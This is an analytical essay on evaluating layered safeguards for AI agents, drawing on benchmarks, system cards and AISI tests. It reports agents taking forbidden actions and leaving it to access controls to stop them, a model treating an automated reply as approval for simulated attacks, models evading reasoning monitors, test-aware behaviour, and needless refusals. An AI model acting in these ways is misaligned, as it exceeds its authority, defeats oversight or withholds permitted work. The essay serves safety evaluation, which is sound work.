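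A model that can tell a staged demand from a real one may behave differently in each, unlike a shutdown valve, which closes the same way in a test as in an accident. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of test cases as tests and always asks for approval in them. Only about 30 of 300 clean results then come from cases it took to be real, and 30 clean results support an upper bound of about 10% on its failure rate, instead of the 1% that 300 would support. If it recognizes every test, the 300 results establish nothing about how it behaves in use. Evaluators usually don't know what share of tests the model recognizes, so the bound is uncertain too. Drawing test cases from real work and having people review a random sample of live cases would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

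### Safeguards that fail together

If two safeguards each fail once in 10 demands, it is tempting to say that both fail together once in 100. The correct calculation is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

The answer is one in 100 only if the second safeguard is as reliable after the first one's failure as it is in general.

| How often the second fails when the first has failed | Both fail |
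|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1 in 100 |
| 30% | 3 in 100 |
| 50% | 5 in 100 |
| 100% (always together) | 10 in 100 |

Each safeguard fails on 10% of demands in every row, so testing them separately can't show which row is true.

Even a rare shared cause can account for most of a good system's failures. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a system of three sensors, of which two must work. Each sensor develops one hidden fault per million hours on average and is tested yearly. If all the faults were independent, the system would fail on about 0.008% of demands. If one fault in 10 instead disables all three sensors at once, the figure rises more than sixfold, to about 0.05%, and the shared cause accounts for roughly seven-eighths of it. Adding a fourth sensor of the same kind would barely reduce the failures from the shared cause.

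Two AI filters may well share blind spots if they were trained on similar data or built on the same underlying model. An agent and a monitor that runs on a copy of the same model may well share them too. An evaluator can test the safeguards together to estimate how often both fail, without assuming that they fail independently. If both safeguards never fail on the same demand across 300 representative demands, the rate of joint failure is below 1% with 95% confidence.

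Stronger safeguards take many more tests to verify. Suppose a developer wants to claim that two filters, each with a failure rate below 1%, fail together less than once in 10,000 demands. Testing them jointly takes 30,000 demands without a joint failure. Testing each filter alone and multiplying the rates takes only 300 demands per filter, again without a failure. The second method avoids more than 29,000 tests by assuming that the filters fail independently, so that assumption needs its own evidence.

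### Scoring a layer by what it adds

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) proposes that evaluators measure how much safer the whole arrangement becomes when an AI system is added, instead of asking whether the system is safe on its own. The paper responds to LabSafety Bench, which tests whether models recognize laboratory hazards. The benchmark's creators considered current models unsafe for deployment because the models scored below 70%. Radpour objects that a model scoring below 70% can still be valuable as a second check on a competent researcher.

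If a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant notices 70%, Radpour calculates that together they miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, compared with 20% for the researcher alone. If the researcher is tired and notices only half the hazards, the same assistant cuts misses from 50% to 15%. That is a reduction of 35 percentage points instead of 14, although the assistant's score when tested alone would be the same in both cases.

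The calculation multiplies the two failure rates, so these gains depend on the errors being independent. With the same individual scores, the share of hazards that both miss could be anywhere from zero to 20%. If the assistant misses 90% of the hazards that the researcher misses, the share missed falls only from 20% to 18%. Radpour argues that the errors should be largely unrelated, since a model doesn't get tired or lose concentration. That is plausible for lapses of attention but much less so for hazards that neither the researcher's training nor the model's data covered. The paper describes correlated errors as the most dangerous case, particularly when people defer to a wrong answer, and calls for future benchmarks to measure both the correlation and whether people act on the warnings.

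People's reactions can reduce the gain in other ways. If the researcher follows only half of the assistant's correct warnings, the gain falls from 14 points to seven. Radpour treats false alarms mainly as a nuisance, but hospital staff habitually dismiss infusion-pump alerts, which suggests that enough false alarms may make a safeguard ineffective.

Comparing the whole system with and without the layer measures the layer's overall effect without requiring a model of how the errors are related. Radpour cites a study of medical diagnosis in which adding AI support reduced the error rate from 22% to 12%. This result already includes the effects of shared blind spots, ignored advice and any new mistakes the AI caused, so it is a better basis for credit than the AI's accuracy when tested alone.

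The added effect of a layer depends on which other safeguards are present. Suppose two filters each stop 90% of dangerous requests and miss the same 10%. Removing either one changes nothing, so each scores zero, yet removing both lets every dangerous request through. A developer who read the two scores separately could conclude that neither filter was worth keeping. Evaluators therefore need to state which other safeguards were running when they measured the effect, and to measure again when one of those safeguards changes.

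## Do AI agents use the safeguards they are given?

How much protection a safeguard adds also depends on what triggers it. Automatic overfill protection on a fuel tank acts without anyone noticing the danger or deciding to respond, so its availability is a reasonable proxy for the protection it provides.

A sensor can measure the danger in a tank, but most of the dangers an AI agent creates can't be measured that way. The danger of deleting a database, for example, depends on whether it holds live data, whether a backup exists and whether its owner wanted it deleted. Many safeguards around agents therefore depend on a judgment, and sometimes nothing forces anyone to make it.

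### What sets an AI safeguard off

The 2001 nuclear guideline gave credit for equipment that a person had to restore, but only if the steps were simple and scripted and required no diagnosis, and a named person was ready to carry them out. The table applies these conditions to AI safeguards.

| What triggers the safeguard | Example | Does it meet the nuclear conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Code that runs on every action | A payment service that refuses transfers above a limit | Yes, for the cases its rule covers |
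| A classifier that runs on every action | A filter that scores each request for danger | Partly: it always runs, but it has to diagnose the danger |
| The model's choice | A tool for asking a person or looking up a missing fact | No: the model has to diagnose the need while doing other work |
| A deployer's or user's setting | A mode that requires approval for each purchase | Only while somebody verifies that the setting is on |
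| Staff | An analyst who reads alerts and can stop the agent | Only for a named person on watch, with a simple scripted response to an unmistakable signal |

Some of the conditions favor a tool that the model must choose to call. Calling it takes one step, the instructions usually describe it, and the model is always there to call it. But the model has to diagnose that the situation calls for the tool while trying to finish the user's task. A developer can remove most of this diagnosis with a routine, such as an instruction to check the limit before every payment. An evaluation would then need to measure whether the model follows the routine.

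Settings, including the prompt that a deployer writes, also change how other safeguards perform. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models tools for fetching records in six regulated fields, including finance and employment, and asked for records that the models had no authority to fetch. With a neutral prompt, GPT-5.2 made no forbidden call in 31% of runs. This rose to 73% when the prompt also told it to verify that each action was authorized, and fell to 16% when the prompt encouraged it to use tools freely. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate varied much less, between 74% and 95%. An evaluator who measures restraint under one prompt may therefore get a rate far from the one a deployer would see under another.

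### Calls that agents leave out

Agents often skip tool calls that a task requires. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 580 office tasks, such as scheduling meetings and answering customers' questions about orders. Each model ran in three software frameworks that companies use to build agents, and another model judged the answers and tool calls against a worked solution. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.5 in the framework from Vectara, where most of the researchers work, scored 74.8%.

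Naik and colleagues conclude that stronger models fail mainly by omitting required calls, which account for 52 to 57% of their failures. That range fits Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. But GPT-OSS-120B was among the lowest scorers, and for Claude Opus 4.5, which had the highest score, the share was only 46 to 48%. A share of failures is also a poor guide to how often an agent omits a call, because it depends on how often the agent fails in other ways. Multiplying it by each model's overall failure rate gives a rough estimate of the share of all tasks, here for one framework, LlamaIndex:

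| Model | Tasks failed | Share of failures from an omitted call | Omitted calls as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 46% | about 12% |
| Qwen3-Max | 33% | 40% | about 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36% | 39% | about 14% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 28% | 52% | about 14% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 29% | 57% | about 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34% | 55% | about 19% |

The estimate assumes one main fault per failed task, but it still casts doubt on the contrast between strong and weak models. DeepSeek-V3.2 omits calls about as often as Gemini-3-Pro but makes more mistakes of other kinds.

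Many of the required calls are not safeguards. In one task, the agent must look up the customer's profile and today's date before it can list recent orders. An agent that skips the date may produce a wrong list, but it hasn't bypassed a protection. Checking a calendar for conflicts before creating an event is closer to a safeguard. The benchmark puts both kinds of omission in the same failure category, so the 52 to 57% is not the share of failures in which an agent skipped a protective step. The result does show that agents skip steps they need for a correct answer, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to take more care with protective steps, whose omission usually goes unnoticed.

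### Knowing a risk and acting on it

An agent might skip a safeguard because it doesn't know that the action is dangerous. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested this on models that are now old, from GPT-4 to DeepSeek-R1. They collected 328 records in which an agent had taken a risky action in a simulated environment, and built three tests from each:

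1. In the knowledge test, the model read a short description, such as an agent deleting files without checking their importance because a disk was nearly full, and said whether this was risky. Models passed more than 98% of the time.
2. In the identification test, the model read the full record of the agent's actions and answered the same question. Pass rates fell to between 60 and 88%.
3. In the execution test, the model took over just before the risky action and chose what to do next. It acted safely in only 5 to 26% of cases.

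The design exaggerates this drop in two ways. First, the right answer in the first two tests is always "yes", so a model that called everything risky would get full marks on them. Second, the researchers drew the records from a pool of 934 runs and kept only those in which an agent had acted dangerously. The execution test therefore uses only situations in which an agent has already failed, so its pass rates are weak evidence of how often an agent acts safely in general.

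A second experiment is more informative. Tang and colleagues had the same underlying model review each action that the agent proposed, after restating it in abstract terms, and send risky ones back for revision. Across eight models, the average pass rate on the execution test rose from 14% to 69%. Safety instructions in the agent's prompt raised it only to 45%. The reviewer had no more knowledge of risk than the agent, so much of the gain probably came from putting the question to the model at every action, in a form it found easy to answer. (The reviewer may still share the agent's blind spots.)

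### Ten models with the same tool

Evaluators can most directly see the difference between having a safeguard and using it by giving several models the same one. Zhang and colleagues did this with the audit tool in 300 pairs of tasks, including the payment task. All ten models had the tool, which returned every missing fact in a single call, so a score based on availability would rate them equally. The table shows results for seven of the models. Its first two columns cover the versions of the tasks in which the rules prohibited the operation.

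| Model | Queried the tool | Acted before querying | Change in tasks with a forbidden operation when the tool was available |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 91.7% | 0.8% | −36.3 points |
| GPT-6-Luna | 83.4% | 0.7% | −18.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.3% | 3.5% | −45.3 points |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 48.4% | 7.0% | −18.0 points |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 43.2% | 38.0% | −12.0 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 16.3% | 72.0% | −3.3 points |
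| GLM-4.7-Flash | 1.7% | 74.7% | −0.7 points |

Access to the tool made all ten models safer, but it barely helped GLM-4.7-Flash. In one typical failure, a user asked another model, MiMo-V2.5-Flash, to export the records of three clients. The region and data fields were authorized, but the agent could not directly read the list of authorized clients. It exported all three clients' records without using the audit tool, which would have shown that only two of them were on the list.

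The rate of use also doesn't determine how much protection a model gets from the tool. GPT-6-Luna queried it slightly more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but gained much less, because it was already cautious. Without the tool, GPT-6-Luna carried out a forbidden operation in 21% of tasks, compared with 65% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Claude-Haiku-5.5 neither queried the tool nor acted in about 45% of cases. A count of tool use would record these cases as failures, even though the agent did no harm. That reluctance also meant it completed only 47% of the permitted versions of the tasks.

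Agents that use the tool also don't always act correctly on its answer. MiMo-V2.5-Pro queried it in 43% of the prohibited cases but then stopped properly in only 16%. GPT-6-Luna sometimes stopped when it should have proceeded. When asked to pay an invoice, it used the tool to confirm that the invoice was unpaid, saw that an earlier payment had been reversed, and then stopped to ask whether the invoice belonged to the right supplier. The evaluators counted this as a needless stop because the payment was permitted.

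GPT-6-Luna and Claude-Haiku-5.5 are the small, fast models in their families, and Zhang and colleagues warn that larger ones may behave differently. The test also made checking easier than it can be in practice, where a check may take hours or require a colleague's time.

### Was there a safe way to finish the task?

Zhang and colleagues built every task around a missing fact, so they know when an agent needed their tool. In open-ended work, an evaluator must first establish whether the agent could have done what the user asked without causing harm. If it could, a refusal was needless, and if it couldn't, the agent needed to step in. Without separating these cases, the evaluator can't calculate how often agents refuse needlessly or how often they step in when needed.

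Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-EVAL*, define the distinction in terms of two sets. Let *F* be the actions that would do what the user asked, given the agent's tools and what it has seen so far. Let *S* be the actions that avoid the particular risk in the scenario. A safe path exists if at least one action is in both sets:

safe path: *F* ∩ *S* ≠ ∅

no safe path: *F* ∩ *S* = ∅

If a user asks an agent to save power by turning off devices nobody needs, the agent can leave the refrigerator on and still do as asked, so a safe path exists. If the user wants every device off, including the refrigerator, the agent can only ask for confirmation, warn the user, propose something else or refuse. Asking may be the right response, but under this definition it counts as an intervention, not as doing the task.

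Shang and colleagues built 1,249 test items from 157 recorded agent tasks. The items include 408 matched pairs that share a goal but differ in whether a safe path exists. Language models proposed and reviewed the labels, and people audited the process. The 20 tested models never saw the labels and had to produce only the next thought and action.

| Models | Unsafe actions when a safe path existed | Unsafe actions when none existed |
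|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| General open-weight | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

A single combined rate hides this difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely on 16.9% of all items, and the same model would have looked worse on a benchmark with more no-safe-path items. The verdicts on individual actions are only fairly reliable. When Shang and colleagues compared safety judgments, a panel of judging models agreed with people in 66 of 84 cases. That is too little agreement to rank models that differ by one or two percentage points, but the gap between the columns is far larger.

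The researchers also changed one feature of a scenario at a time. In 86 cases where an agent had acted safely, they removed the chance for anyone to review or stop the action before it took effect. The agent then acted unsafely in 45 of them. Some of these changes in behavior would happen in any repeated test, but when the researchers instead increased the number of people or things affected, the agent became unsafe in only 14 of 78 cases. In one example, models first held back from sharing customers' personal data with an outside party, but shared it once the user had authorized this in advance and could no longer be reached. An evaluator who credits both the agent's caution and the human review in such a case may be counting part of the same protection twice.

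*SABER*, the test of coding agents, checks whether a safe path existed after each run is over, rather than beforehand. A judging model reads the commands and their effects and decides whether an agent that refused had a safe alternative. The test includes a task only if the files in the agent's workspace contain enough evidence to work out the safe solution. In 186 of the 716 tasks, the request is harmless and nobody is attacking the agent, but the agent can choose between risky and safer ways of doing the work. The 13 models caused harm in 68.3% of the runs that counted, and even the best one, Claude Opus 4.6, did so in 60.2%.

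The harm rates exclude runs in which the agent failed at the task or refused needlessly. This stops a model from looking safe by being incompetent, but it affects comparisons between models. Over all the tasks, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3.5 model have nearly the same harm rate, 72.4% and 73.4%, but DeepSeek-V3 was unable to do the task in 26% of its runs and Qwen in only 7%. Counting all runs, harm occurred in about 54% of DeepSeek's and 68% of Qwen's. The rates that exclude some runs are better for judging how an agent behaves when it can do the task, and the rates over all runs are better for estimating how much damage a deployment will do.

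Both benchmarks tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but when a safe path was available, the rate of unsafe behavior was about 6% in Shang and colleagues' benchmark and 60% in the coding benchmark. The rates differ partly because Shang and colleagues scored a single decision, while the coding benchmark scores a whole run and counts it as unsafe if it includes one harmful command. If each decision independently had a 6% chance of being unsafe, about 60% of runs with 15 such decisions would include at least one unsafe one. Few runs probably contain that many risky decisions, so the tasks must differ too. The coding tasks were chosen to contain tempting shortcuts, and neither benchmark's figure is an estimate of the rate of unsafe behavior in ordinary work.

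### Safeguards that don't wait for the model

Software can block an action without relying on the model's judgment. Cartagena and Teixeira compared runs without any controls to runs in which fixed rules outside the model blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the results. They counted a leak when a model attempted a forbidden call and personal data then appeared in its answer. With neutral prompts, the external rules reduced the leak rate in all six models. The reduction was 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 31 for GLM-4.7, the largest of the six.

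The share of runs in which a model attempted a forbidden call didn't detectably change, although the test could have missed an effect smaller than 10 to 13 percentage points. Cartagena and Teixeira describe this as the absence of a detectable deterrent. But the models had little chance to be deterred, because they learned about the enforcement only when the software denied a call, and by then the attempt already counted against them. A model that knew about the rules in advance might attempt fewer forbidden calls, or it might attempt more because it relied on the rules. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized the prompt as an attempt to manipulate it and resolved not to go along, but then requested four production credentials anyway, reasoning that it could "let the access controls handle" the matter. The controls blocked the request, which would otherwise have gone through.

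Attempts matter even when the block is good, because every attempt is a demand on it:

rate of harm = rate of attempts × failure rate of the block

If a block fails once in 100 attempts (an invented figure), a model that makes a forbidden attempt in 70% of runs will get through about 7 times in 1,000 runs, and a model that makes one in 20% of runs will get through about twice. An evaluator who counts only completed harms would need thousands of runs to see that difference, but one who counts attempts would see it within a few dozen runs.

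Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, also separated attempts from completed violations. They put two older open models in charge of transfers at a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. One version blocked prohibited transfers, and the other recorded them but let them through. On requests that required some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 70B attempted a violation in 82% of cases in the version that blocked them and completed one in 41% in the version that didn't.

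The 41% comes from the bank that was supposed to stop no violations, so the comparison doesn't show that blocking stopped half of them. If the model had behaved the same way in both banks, it should have completed violations in the permissive bank about as often as it attempted them in the first. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to execution constraints or enforcement by the environment, which the permissive bank was meant to lack. The 82% still shows how heavily the first bank relied on its block. But both figures are for one type of request, and Llama's violation rate ranged from 12% to 85% across the types tested.

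Fixed rules like these can block only what somebody has specified. A classifier or a second model can catch dangers that are harder to define, but it will miss some. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested their own system, which evaluates every tool call before it runs, on 400 scenarios with each of four models. The share of runs with unsafe actions fell from 10.6% to 7.7%, with no measurable loss of completed tasks. A check that ran every time therefore still let through nearly three-quarters of the unsafe actions. Giving the agent a chance to revise a blocked plan lowered the rate to 7.1%, but this extra reduction could easily be due to chance.

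The checks that Naik and colleagues built had a similar scope. They run when the agent proposes a tool call, so an agent that answers without proposing one does not trigger them. One check detects when the agent has skipped a required tool. Together, the checks turned 30 of Claude Opus 4.5's 151 failed tasks into successes and caused failures in only 2 of the 429 tasks it had completed correctly.

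### Refusing in words while acting

Cartagena and Teixeira's main finding is that models sometimes refused a request in their answer after making the forbidden tool call. GPT-5.2 did this in 21% of runs with a neutral prompt, and the researchers still found 219 cases across the six models when the prompt stressed safety. An evaluator who read only the answers would have credited these refusals, even though they did not prevent the forbidden calls.

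In 1,600 runs without any guardrail, Verma and colleagues found one case of an agent refusing and acting at the same time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to loosen the permissions on a sensitive system file while changing them to a different but still unsuitable setting. The researchers suggest they may have found so few cases because newer models have improved, because the scenarios differ, or because their definition is strict in requiring the refusal and the action to be simultaneous.

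Improvement can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.2 was in both studies. It refused in words while taking a forbidden action in 21% of runs in Cartagena and Teixeira's study, but in none of 400 runs in the other. The scenarios certainly matter. Most of Cartagena and Teixeira's were designed to press the model into a forbidden call, and GPT-5.2 made one in 69% of runs with a neutral prompt. In the other study, it acted unsafely in only 32 runs (8%). But at the first study's ratio of verbal refusals to forbidden calls, about ten of those 32 runs would have included a refusal.

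The definition probably explains much of the rest. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the final message, after all the tool calls ended. A model that fetched the records and then declined to hand them over would count under their definition but probably not under the stricter one. Such a refusal comes too late to stop the access, though it may still limit the disclosure.

The disagreement matters less for scoring safeguards than it might seem, because evaluators in both studies had to look at the tool calls to know whether the model had held back. The unguarded runs that Verma and colleagues report contained about 170 unsafe actions, nearly all without any refusal in words.

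### Keeping the shutdown outside the model

A designer can often build in a safeguard so that the model doesn't have to decide whether to use it. In the payment task, the audit tool provides the approver's limit only if the agent queries it, which Qwen3-14B does only 16% of the time. The payment service could instead look up the limit itself and reject any transfer above it. The model's query rate would then not matter for this rule, and an evaluator could grant credit after inspecting and testing the payment service alone.

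Such a rule blocks only what its wording covers. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the user wanted to move $2,000 at the permissive bank, and the agent sent two transfers of $1,000. Each was within the limit, but the bank's policy also prohibited splitting a transfer to get around the limit. A rule that checks transfers one at a time would have allowed both. The bank would need to keep a running total, and someone would have to anticipate that need before an agent found the gap.

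For harm that no specific rule anticipates, a designer can add a shutdown that watches a few simple quantities, such as the money moved in a day, the number of files deleted or the volume of data leaving the network. This copies the arrangement at a fuel tank, with the AI agent in place of the control system that regulates the filling. The agent needs no credit as a safeguard. The shutdown earns credit from its own tested failure rate, provided that it is independent of the agent in each of its parts:

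- It takes its measurements from the bank's ledger or the file system, and not from the agent's account of what it did.
- Its logic is ordinary code running on a separate system, with limits that the agent has no permission to change.
- It acts by withdrawing the agent's credentials or cutting its connection, so it works even if the agent ignores a command to stop.
- If the shutdown itself fails, access ends. For example, the agent's credentials could expire every five minutes unless the shutdown renews them.

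A stop button that sends a message to the agent's own program fails the third condition. It has the same flaw as the British vapor-recovery units whose overfill protection depended on the control system it was supposed to back up. An approval rule that exists only in the agent's conversation history is even weaker, as the case of the deleted emails showed.

The shutdown also has to start before losses reach the most the company can tolerate, because the agent can keep sending money until its credentials are withdrawn. Suppose an agent can send five $1,000 transfers a second and withdrawing its credentials takes ten seconds. It could send another $50,000 in that time, so a company that can tolerate a $200,000 loss has to set the limit that triggers the shutdown at $150,000 or less. The limit could be higher if the agent were slower or the shutdown faster, but it would have to be lower if several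 agents were working at once.

This works for harm that builds up, but not for a single email that discloses a trade secret or a single command that erases the only copy of a database, because the damage is done before any total changes. Those actions need a check beforehand. If the check depends on what the email says, a classifier or a person has to do it, and both make errors.

Stopping an agent can also cause damage. An agent that loses access halfway through moving a database may leave incomplete records in both places. The designer therefore has to decide in advance what state the system should stop in, and may need a simple program that finishes or reverses the work. The owner can test this by triggering the shutdown while an agent is mid-task and then trying to recover the data.

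## What AI evaluations credit today

Some evaluations test a safeguard while it is running, for example by triggering a shutdown in the middle of a task. Many of the best-known results on AI models instead come from tests in which evaluators turn safeguards off to see what the model can do without them. A safety score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which safeguards were running during the test.

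### Safeguards off, on, or both

Developers protect a model mainly by training it to refuse harmful requests and by adding separate safeguards, chiefly classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. An evaluator can therefore test three versions of the model.

| Version tested | What the result measures |
|---|---|
| No refusal training and no classifiers | What the model could do for someone who got past every safeguard |
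| Refusal training only | The model's own restraint |
| The full product | The protection that users encounter |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, mixes the last two. Its jailbreak tests, in which attackers try to get harmful help from the model, ran without the classifiers that protect the public product, and OpenAI says these tests measure only one layer. Its tests for users under 18 ran with the protections for that age group in place. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because only the under-18 tests covered the whole system.

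*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organization FAR.AI, argues that companies should report results both with and without safeguards. Results without safeguards show how dangerous the model could be if someone jailbreaks it, retrains it to stop refusing or steals an unprotected copy. Results with safeguards show whether the safeguards work. If a company publishes only results with safeguards, its model may pass because it knows too little to be dangerous, and the company would then use untested safeguards on a more capable successor.

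They illustrated this with four models that are long out of date. They measured each model's knowledge with chemistry questions, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
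| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 knew about the same amount but differed in how often they complied with requests, which a knowledge test alone would not have shown. Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with few requests, as did o1, but o1 knew more and so could have revealed more. Measuring only compliance would have missed this.

The study is only a demonstration. Bowen and colleagues had no access to models without safeguards, so they used questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal, and they call their risk thresholds arbitrary. The two columns also measure different things, so subtracting one from the other does not show what the safeguards contributed. To measure that, an evaluator has to run the same tasks with and without the safeguard.

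### What a rate of 29.2% says about the product

In September 2026, AISI published a pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra, run with the classifiers against cyber misuse switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, slipping malicious code into software that other people build on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. The targets were all simulated and lay outside the scope of the task.

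This measures the model's restraint without the classifiers' contribution. The rate for the public product also depends on the share of attempts the classifiers miss. If they missed one attack in 100 (an invented figure), GPT-6 Astra would complete an attack in about 0.3% of runs like these. If they missed one in 10, the rate would be about 3%. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behavior, but that doesn't establish how often they succeed. Few customers give a model tasks like AISI's, so neither result would be the rate in everyday use. AISI also considers it a major limitation that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

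The comparison between models is more useful. GPT-6 Astra's rate is 4.6 times GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the classifiers miss the same share of both models' attacks, 4.6 times as many of Astra's get through. To keep that number at Sol's level, OpenAI would need classifiers that miss about a fifth as large a share of Astra's attacks.

The same test shows that counting safeguard use can be badly misleading. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, while the two older models never asked. The approval step looked available, but no person was there to answer. An automated reply told the model to use its best judgment, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An evaluator who gave points for asking for approval would have ranked GPT-6 Astra first, although it made the most attacks.

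In OpenAI's own simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be right, since a model may behave better in ordinary coding and worse when a security exercise gives it an incentive to go outside its limits. A company should give more weight to OpenAI's figure if it uses the model for coding, and to AISI's if it uses the model for security testing.

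Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a newer AISI test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The simulated company also had no security staff, and AISI had turned off a Windows protection for stored passwords because it worked poorly in the simulation. A router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

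AISI says that a real attacker would also have to deal with the safeguards on frontier models and any security team that responds. That is reasonable, but it credits those barriers for existing. The test measured what happens without them, so it provides no evidence of how many attacks they would stop.

### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

AISI has helped to develop a method that gives safeguards credit according to how much they slow an attacker down. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, apply it to an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below some threshold. The method has six steps:

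1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. A red team, people paid to defeat the safeguards, tries to get the requests answered. The developer records how many answers each member gets and how long it takes, and grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards).
3. The developer doesn't ban red-team accounts during this test, because bans would interrupt it. A second team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the developer adds that time to the first team's results.
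4. The developer combines the results into a curve, *E(r)*, the time a novice would lose to the safeguards while getting *r* answers.
5. A model of novices' behavior converts the lost time into a level of risk.
6. After release, the red team keeps working. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

The fifth step carries most of the argument. It starts from the idea that people give up. Let *a* be the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage from a successful one, *f(t)* the distribution of the time people are willing to spend, and *p(t)* the chance of success after time *t*. Then

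risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p(t)* *f(t)* *dt*

The developer calculates this for a world without the assistant and for one with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the risk that the product adds. If a novice can use *Q* answers a day, getting *r* answers takes *r*/*Q* days without safeguards and *r*/*Q* + *E(r)* days with them. Clymer and colleagues assume that the novice's chance of success is the same at both times, so safeguards reduce risk only by making people take longer.

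Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice needs 100 answers and can use five a day, which takes 20 days. The safeguards add 60 days, raising the total to 80. There are ten attempts a year. Half of the people who try would persist for 20 days but only a tenth for 80, and 2% of those who get all their answers succeed. The safeguards therefore cut the expected number of successes from 0.1 a year to 0.02. If 0.01 a year would have happened without any AI, the assistant adds 0.01 a year with the safeguards, compared with 0.09 without them. The safeguards get credit for the difference of 0.08 a year.

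This handles determined attackers better than a simple pass rate because safeguards get credit for delaying the red team, even if every member eventually gets through. It also shows how quickly that credit can disappear. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on any request, the 60 days shrink to almost nothing and the risk climbs back toward its old level. Clymer and colleagues simulate this with example settings and find that the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to finish their attempts. The one-month deadline therefore leaves a margin.

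That margin depends on attacks being slow. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, and a month's notice does not help against an attack that finishes within a day. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover harms this quick. They also stress that the parameters are highly uncertain, so the final number is only as reliable as the experts' guesses about how many people would try and how long they would persist.

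The method assumes in three places that the safeguards are running. The red team must test safeguards no stronger than those in the released product. The main claim holds only "if safeguards are kept in place", and a separate claim is that they will be. The evidence for that is the developer's own commitments and a judgment that nobody outside the company is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards.

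That is a fair starting point for a public product, though a record from the live system, such as a signed proof that the guardrail ran, would make it stronger. But the people best placed to switch off a safeguard work for the company or its testers. The safety case covers novices who misuse the assistant, so these people fall outside its scope. It also assumes that the assistant can't cause large-scale harm on its own. So a developer couldn't simply apply the resulting credit to an agent with access to the company's own computers.

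### What the companies' own reports credit

Developers now explicitly address internal use of their models. OpenAI says that a model with GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills needs safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorized actions by the model itself, during development and before release. According to the system card, OpenAI monitors every internal use of the model with tools and pages people who can stop the work. New models also have to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them, and OpenAI paused work that didn't meet the new rules.

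OpenAI tested the monitoring by instructing GPT-6 Astra to evade it. The model sometimes succeeded on certain sabotage tasks, and it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning. These results are unflattering, but they are better evidence than a statement that monitoring exists. The test didn't cover the human response, so a drill would have to show whether the person paged stops the work in time.

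There are reasons to give the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra both more and less credit than those on its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI built Control Room, a central system that watches the models' tasks and can stop them, before expanding internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra. But the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that in some tests this model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitoring of its reasoning. If Control Room relies on that monitoring, it may have less reliable information about which tasks to stop. Early tests also showed that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well. OpenAI responded by making them refuse more high-risk requests, which makes them less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

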